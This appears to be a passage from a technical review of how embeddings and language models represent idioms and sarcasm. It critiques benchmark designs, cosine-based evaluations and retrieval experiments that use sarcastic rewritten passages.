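In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) looked for an idiom's meaning in the small language model Gemma 2 2B by comparing "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy." Gomes compared the vectors at the last token, because in a left-to-right model only that token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. By layer 4, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was about 0.6.

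That figure means little by itself, because even unrelated texts have high cosines in such models. Gomes therefore changed one word at a time, as in "That was a slice of cake" or "That was a piece of pie". These versions keep the grammar, the opening words and nearly the same literal meaning, but lose the idiom. Their cosines with "That was easy" stayed at or below about 0.45, so neither the shared "That was" nor the topic of cake explains the higher figure. In "kicked the bucket", Gomes could replace "kicked" with "booted" but not with "kicks", because "kicks the bucket" still means dying.

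After layer 4, the cosines of the idiom and the altered versions rose together. Gomes attributes this to the changing geometry of the space, not to any further change in meaning.

The comparison does not control for familiarity. "A piece of cake" is a common phrase and "a piece of cupcake" is not, and the model may process common phrases differently. Comparing the idiom with "That was hard" would also help, because opposites often have similar vectors. A high cosine with "easy" might show only that the model associates the phrase with the topic of difficulty.

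Gomes then traced how this change happens in Gemma 2 2B, which has eight attention heads in each layer, each computing its own attention weights. Gomes ran the model on the idiom, replacing one internal connection at a time with its values from an altered version, and counted a connection as important if the replacement changed the cosine with "That was easy" by more than a small threshold. In layers 0 to 2, attention carried information from "piece" to "cake", and the idiomatic meaning emerged in layers 3 and 4.

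Across eight idioms, nearly all the processing took place at the last token. Disrupting one attention head in layer 2 lowered the cosine by 0.09 to 0.20 for six of them. This head matched "bucket" strongly with "kicked" (a dot product of 72) but weakly with "missed" (10), even though "missed" is also part of an idiom, "missed the boat". Gomes concludes that each idiom has its own direction in the space where this head compares words, rather than all idioms sharing one.

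These results suggest that He and colleagues' test underestimates left-to-right models. The test averages the vectors of all the tokens in a compound, but Llama 2 computes the vector for "grey" before it processes "matter", so half of the average cannot reflect the idiom unless the earlier context suggests it.

### Ratings from people and models

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models rate sentences. The 240 sentences, most of them from the internet, include idioms such as "bite the bullet" and altered versions such as "eat the bullet". Each sentence came with 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or concerning it was, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The analysis used answers from several language models and from 211 students, each of whom rated about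 32 sentences.

For each type of sentence, the researchers averaged the ratings over sentences and correlated the human averages with the model's. They then treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector, calculated the distances between sentences, and checked whether these distances followed a similar pattern for people and models. With the more detailed of two prompts, GPT-4's overall correlation with people was 0.76 for the averages and 0.64 for the distances. Gemma 2 9B had 0.71 and 0.65, and Llama 3.2 3B had 0.30 and 0.19.

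For idioms, the newer Gemma models reached 0.76 to 0.79 on the averages, but their agreement on the distances remained relatively weak. A model may thus roughly match how people rate idioms in general without matching their judgments of which idioms are alike. Part of this gap could be noise, because averaging over sentences removes random variation that the distances retain.

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that model size makes no consistent difference, based on Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. These models come from three successive generations, so they differ in more than size. The study also provides little evidence about embeddings, because its "representations" are the models' answers, not their internal vectors.

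### Absent or masked

*IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 text encoders on idioms. Each query uses a phrase such as "break the ice" literally or idiomatically, and the encoder has to find short texts that express the same meaning. The paper also tests whether focusing on the phrase or training a little on other idioms improves the results. Both should help if the encoders' vectors contain idiomatic meaning but shared words and topics obscure it.

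For each of 107 phrases, the collection has 40 texts that use it literally, 20 that use it idiomatically and 40 that express the idiomatic meaning in other words. An idiomatic query therefore has 60 correct results and a literal query has 40. The table gives the percentage of correct texts among the first 60 results for idiomatic queries and the first 40 for literal ones. It also gives a score out of 100 for the top ten results, with higher-ranked results counting more.

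| Method | First 60 or 40 results | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching), whole query | 36.0 | 59.1 |
| BM25, phrase only | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| E5, whole query | 20.0 | 38.5 |
| E5, phrase's tokens only | 30.2 | 52.5 |
| E5, whole query, after training | 55.4 | 81.8 |
| InstructOR-xl, whole query | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| InstructOR-xl, phrase's tokens only | 56.0 | 74.6 |

In the rows for the phrase's tokens, the encoder still processes the whole query, but only the contextual embeddings of the phrase are averaged. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues found that this improved results for most encoders, and that an instruction pointing to the phrase also helped.

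However, a system can score 50 without any grasp of meaning. Suppose it finds all 60 texts that contain the phrase but cannot tell literal from idiomatic uses. For an idiomatic query, 20 of the texts are correct, and for a literal query 40 are, so it averages 50% on both measures. BM25 gets almost exactly this score from the phrase alone.

Only the part of a score above 50 is evidence of something more. InstructOR-xl scored 74.6 in the top ten without extra training, so its vectors for the phrase already help to separate the two uses. E5 reached 81.8 after training on 440 queries about 22 phrases that were not in the test. It cannot have learned what the test idioms mean from those examples, so the network must already have contained information that its original vectors gave too little weight.

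That information may still concern only whether the phrase is used literally or idiomatically, because a text about breaking actual ice is likely to mention water or cold. A system that separated the two uses perfectly but found no paraphrases could still fill the top ten with correct texts, and would score about 67% on the longer lists. No encoder in the study reached 67%, even after training, so the overall scores do not show that any of them reliably connects an idiom with its paraphrase.

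Whether an idiom's meaning is missing or only masked therefore depends on the vectors. A sum of static word vectors does not contain the meaning of "gravy train", although comparing the words with their context can reveal that the phrase isn't literal. In Gemma 2 2B, and in some of the Llama 2 examples, the meanings of familiar idioms seem to be present but masked. They appear mainly at the phrase's last token, alongside the literal meaning, and averaging over a 23-word sentence gives that token only about 4% of the weight. For BERT and for rarer idioms, the evidence does not yet show whether the meaning is masked or missing.

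## Sarcasm: texts that mean the opposite of what they say

Unlike a negated sentence, a sarcastic one usually has no word or prefix that marks the reversal. "Lovely weather" is praise in sunshine and a complaint in the rain, but a text encoder that receives only those two words must produce the same vector in both cases. When the text itself contains a cue to the sarcasm, embeddings built on large language models capture some of it, while those from smaller encoders mostly reflect the vocabulary. Several published figures are hard to interpret because of how researchers built the tests.

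### A cue outside the words

*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, a 2025 paper, treats a text as sarcastic if

sign(L) ≠ sign(E)

L is the literal sentiment of the text, and E is the sentiment people would expect from a remark in that situation. For "Lovely weather", L is always positive, but E is positive in sunshine and negative in rain. If the input doesn't describe the weather, the encoder cannot compute E, however much it is trained.

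The definition is too broad, because someone who enjoys rain can say the same words sincerely. According to *Sarc7* (2025), a benchmark of seven types of sarcasm, the meaning also depends on the speaker's intent, the emotional tone and shared context. Tepperman and Traum (2006) found in *yeah right* that the melody and rhythm of speech were not enough to recognise sarcasm, but the sound quality of the voice and the context together worked about as well as a human annotator.

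People also have trouble with texts that lack context. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) lists posts that a language model misjudged. One of them, "Would they take it back?", is labeled ironic in its dataset, but a human checker who saw only the post was not sure.

### Fish and bicycles

Some sarcastic sentences contain a clue that they are sarcastic. Joshi, Tripathi and colleagues (2016), in *Are Word Embedding-based Features Useful for Sarcasm Detection?*, give the example "A woman needs a man like a fish needs a bicycle". None of its words expresses a feeling, so a program that looks for clashes between positive and negative words finds nothing. But the word2vec cosine similarity is 0.77 for "man" and "woman" and only 0.13 for "fish" and "bicycle", and this contrast is a clue to the sarcasm.

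To use such contrasts, Joshi and colleagues found each word's most similar and least similar partner in the sentence. They took the highest and lowest cosine among the most similar pairs, and did the same for the least similar pairs, which gives four numbers per sentence. They tested these numbers on 3,629 quotations from the book site Goodreads. Users had tagged 759 of the quotations "sarcastic" and the rest "philosophy".

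A classifier that used only the four numbers had an F1 score of 69.5%, compared with 72.5% for one that used the words themselves. How good these scores are depends on how F1 was calculated. If it was calculated only for the sarcastic quotations, labeling every quotation sarcastic would score 35%. If it was averaged over both groups, weighted by size, labeling none of them sarcastic would score 70%, about the same as the classifier that used the four numbers.

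The better test is whether similarity scores improve an existing detector. The abstract reports gains of around 4% for three of four earlier feature sets. The detailed word2vec results are weaker. One feature set gained about 4 points, another gained 1.5, a third gained 0.2, and the fourth lost 0.9. When Joshi and colleagues kept only words that all four types of vectors covered, the average gain was 1.1 points for word2vec and 0.7 for GloVe.

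The detector's mistakes show why the gain is small. It labeled a love quotation sarcastic because the quotation compares a person to a ripple vanishing in an ocean, and metaphors also join dissimilar words. It missed the sarcasm in "I suppose the apple ate the cheese" because "apple" and "cheese" have a fairly high cosine of 0.41 and the sarcasm depends on the rest of the conversation. Gong and colleagues' method for idioms, which projects a phrase onto the subspace of its context, has the same limit because it detects a poor fit but not the reason for it.

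*PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models that read images can make this distinction. Each picture has a literal caption, a sarcastic one, and one that simply doesn't match, so a model that treats every mismatch as sarcasm gets the third kind wrong.

### Why a classifier can score 12.5%

Sun and colleagues presented a set of tests of implied meaning at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. One is a sarcasm task from the Pragmatics Understanding Benchmark, a set of 14 tasks described in *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024). In it, one speaker makes a plain statement, and a second replies "yeah" and adds a figurative remark. The task is to decide whether the second speaker agrees or is being sarcastic.

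Sun and colleagues followed MTEB's standard procedure. They computed an embedding for each text and trained a classifier on the embeddings without retraining the encoders.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.0% |
| Bag of tokens | 12.5% |
| Eight encoder-only models | 32.8–42.8% |
| OpenAI's small embedding | 35.5% |
| OpenAI's large embedding | 55.5% |
| Three embeddings built on large language models | 63.0–69.0% |

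A classifier that has learned nothing should get about half the answers right, because the two labels are equally common. A score of 12.5% means that the tokens carry information about the label, but the classifier usually predicts the wrong label from it.

The reason may be how Sravanthi and colleagues made the texts. They adapted Fig-QA, a dataset of paired figurative phrases with different meanings, from *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022). Such pairs can produce four texts that share nearly all their words. In this grid, the top-left text is a shortened example from the benchmark, and the other three are invented to complete the pattern.

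| First speaker | Reply: "Yeah right, like a broken piano" | Reply: "Yeah right, like a new piano" |
|---|---|---|
| "His teeth are straight" | sarcastic | agrees |
| "His teeth are crooked" | agrees | sarcastic |

Changing either the statement or the reply reverses the label. A classifier based on tokens gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Let +1 stand for agreement and −1 for sarcasm, and suppose the classifier has fitted every text except the one with "crooked" and "broken". Its score for that text is then

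(crooked, new) + (straight, broken) − (straight, new) = −1 − 1 − 1 = −3

So it labels the omitted text "sarcastic" with high confidence, although the speakers agree. Leaving out any one of the other three texts instead gives the same kind of error. These errors come from the parallelogram rule used in the analogy test, which has to fail here.

The published scores are all consistent with a test on 400 of the task's 2,000 texts, which would leave 1,600 for training. If the dataset contains all four versions of each text, every test text has two other versions that share its statement or its reply but have the opposite label. With a random split, at least one of those two would be in the training data 96% of the time.

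Neither paper gives this explanation, and it rests on the design of the task rather than a check of the individual texts. One test would be to keep all versions of a text on the same side of the split. If the explanation is right, the token baseline should then rise to about 50%.

If this explanation is right, the low scores of the encoder-only models mainly reflect how strongly their vectors depend on vocabulary. E5-Mistral, the best of the three embeddings built on language models, scored 69%, which is then more impressive than it looks because the classifier had to overcome a misleading cue. The classifier could do that only if the vector encodes how the two remarks relate, which a sum of separate contributions from each remark can't encode.

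The task is also easier than most real sarcasm in one respect, because the first speaker states the expectation that the reply contradicts. A model that does well on one collection of real sarcasm may also do poorly on another. Yi and colleagues trained BERT on sarcastic forum posts and got an F1 score of 0.80 on similar posts, but only 0.30 on tweets labelled by the people who wrote them.

### Choosing a meaning by cosine alone

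For three other tasks in the benchmark, Sun and colleagues embedded a figurative sentence and two possible meanings, then chose the meaning more similar to the sentence, without training a classifier. For "He was looking like a wounded lion", the options are that he looked fierce and that he looked gentle.

Two of the tasks add a hint, which the encoder processes together with the sentence. The helpful hint explains why the right answer makes sense, for example that a wounded lion is still dangerous, so he would look fierce. The contrastive hint explains why the other answer is wrong, for example that a wounded lion would not be gentle.

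| System | No hint | Helpful hint | Contrastive hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of tokens | 50.4% | 74.7% | 32.7% |
| Encoder-only models | 59.9–78.0% | 78.6–88.5% | 39.0–61.5% |
| OpenAI's large embedding | 83.9% | 91.8% | 58.4% |
| Embeddings built on language models | 69.0–88.6% | 82.7–94.5% | 48.5–62.9% |

The first column is good evidence for cosine similarity. Linq-Mistral chose the right meaning 88.6% of the time, even though shared tokens don't help there and the two options are often near-opposites.

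Words can easily override that ability, as the last column shows. Adding a contrastive hint lowered Linq-Mistral's accuracy to 61.4%, even though the hint is true and points to the right answer. The hint contains the word "gentle", which makes the combined text more similar to the wrong option, as explicit negation does in other tests. Sravanthi and colleagues found that people's accuracy on these tasks differed by only one point.

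### Is the improvement marginal?

Sun and colleagues conclude that even state-of-the-art embeddings achieve only "marginal" gains over lexical baselines on implicit meaning. Across the seven datasets, the token baseline averaged 62.2%, the encoder-only models averaged 64.8% to 69.8%, and the best model, GTE-Qwen, averaged 75.2%.

"Marginal" fits the weakest encoder, which gained less than 3 points, but not GTE-Qwen, which made about a third fewer errors than the baseline. The paper's discussion of the results is more careful than its abstract. It applies the word to encoder-only models, says the larger ones do better, and describes the problem as uneven generalisation rather than complete failure.

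The gap between the token baseline and the embedding models varies widely by task. On the political leaning of news articles, E5-Mistral scored 71.5% and the baseline 41.6%. On one test of whether a sentence implies another, the baseline scored 86.0% and OpenAI's large embedding 83.1%. The odd result on sarcasm hardly affects the overall comparison, because sarcasm is one of ten tasks within one of the seven datasets. Replacing the baseline's 12.5% with 50% would raise its overall average by about half a point.

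### Sarcastic passages in search results

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, studied how sarcasm affects a search system that supplies passages to a language model. They had five language models rewrite Wikipedia passages in a sarcastic tone, in some cases after changing the facts. They then added about a million of the rewritten passages to the search collection, making up 4.5% of it, and ran three dense retrievers on questions from real web searches.

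| Retriever | Sarcastic share of first results | Correct passage first, before | Correct passage first, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | 11.8% | 36.1% | 32.1% |
| LLM-Embedder | 9.7% | 27.6% | 25.2% |
| BGE-M3 | 16.2% | 34.9% | 29.2% |

Sarcastic passages thus came first two to nearly four times as often as their share of the collection would suggest. That share is the wrong comparison, because the language models rewrote passages that GPL had already retrieved for these same questions. Nearly all of the added passages were therefore on the same topics as the questions.

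It is fairer to compare the sarcastic passages with their originals. If each top-ranked passage had one sarcastic rewrite with exactly the same vector, about half of the first results would be sarcastic. The actual figures are far lower, so the rewriting probably moved most passages' vectors away from those of the questions. Reichman and colleagues also found that the sarcastic passages near a correct result were rarely rewrites of that result.

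Machine-written style could still explain part of the effect. Retrievers may rank machine-written text higher whatever its tone, and the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of sarcasm because every sarcastic passage was machine-written. A classifier trained on human Reddit comments distinguished the sarcastic passages from plain ones 96.9% of the time, so the rewrites must share some features with human sarcasm.

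The experiment lacks a control set of passages that the same models rewrote in a neutral tone. Reichman and colleagues had already produced versions in ten other tones, including anger and happiness, but did not add them to the search collection. If angry passages ranked as high as sarcastic ones, sarcasm would not be the cause of the high ranking.

### Grading irony with cosine

Yi and colleagues used cosine similarity to judge whether GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 understood irony. They asked the models to restate ironic posts without the irony, then computed the cosine between BERT embeddings of each restatement and of the meaning supplied by the post's author. They took a score of 1 to mean perfect understanding. With their prompting method, most scores fell between 0.7 and 0.9.

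The reasoning is circular because it relies on cosine similarity to detect the kind of reversal that cosine similarity tends to miss. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly restated the post "I see that your team played well today!" as "I see that your team played poorly today". If a model missed the irony and repeated the post, its output would differ from the correct restatement by only one word.

The scores therefore need a baseline, which is the cosine between the unchanged post and the author's meaning. If copying the post scores almost as well as restating it, the measure doesn't show whether the sarcasm was understood. Scores of 0.7 to 0.9 are also not high in themselves, since Parupudi found an average cosine of 0.55 between random texts in plain BERT.

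The same problem affects a more pessimistic conclusion by Yi and colleagues, who infer that the model relies heavily on literal interpretation because its restatements were consistently closer to the literal posts than to the intended meanings. Closeness to the original doesn't prove a misunderstanding, since the correct restatement about the team would also have a high cosine with the literal post. The conclusion may still be right. GPT-3.5 returned "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" unchanged, and when a wife asked for a cup of tea by remarking that her husband can't find the kitchen, it interpreted the remark as a comment on his sense of direction.

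Human judges avoid the circularity. Yi and colleagues used them to score the models' explanations of the irony, but not the restatements.

### Leaving sarcasm to models that read the text

Even if a language model can infer that a text is sarcastic, a search system first chooses which texts the model will see. If the embeddings used for that search ignore a writer's stance or intent, the relevant text may never reach the model. Sun and colleagues raise this problem in response to the view that embeddings should stay fast and general and leave such inference to language models, which can reason about the whole text. They accept that embeddings need not replace those models.

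When Reichman and colleagues replaced every retrieved passage with a sarcastic version that kept the facts, the accuracy of four language models changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points, so the sarcastic tone did little harm. When the retrievers could also return sarcastic passages with false facts, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points. The models could extract facts from sarcastic text, but they did not reliably treat sarcasm as a reason to doubt what a passage said.

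Even a model that reads the full text can fail to detect sarcasm. On the benchmark's sarcasm task, Llama 2 70B had an accuracy of 59%, calculated from the counts that Sravanthi and colleagues published, and it gave the same answer to about 85% of the texts. Human accuracy is unclear, because it works out to 81% from the published counts but about 97% from a reported correlation of 0.94. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models probably do much better.

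Even a perfect reader needs to know the situation to recognize sarcasm. A language model that receives only "Lovely weather" has no more information about the rain than an encoder does. Both can use the previous message or a description of the scene if a developer includes it in the input. The language model can then interpret the remark in light of each new question, whereas a search index stores one vector for it before anyone asks a question.
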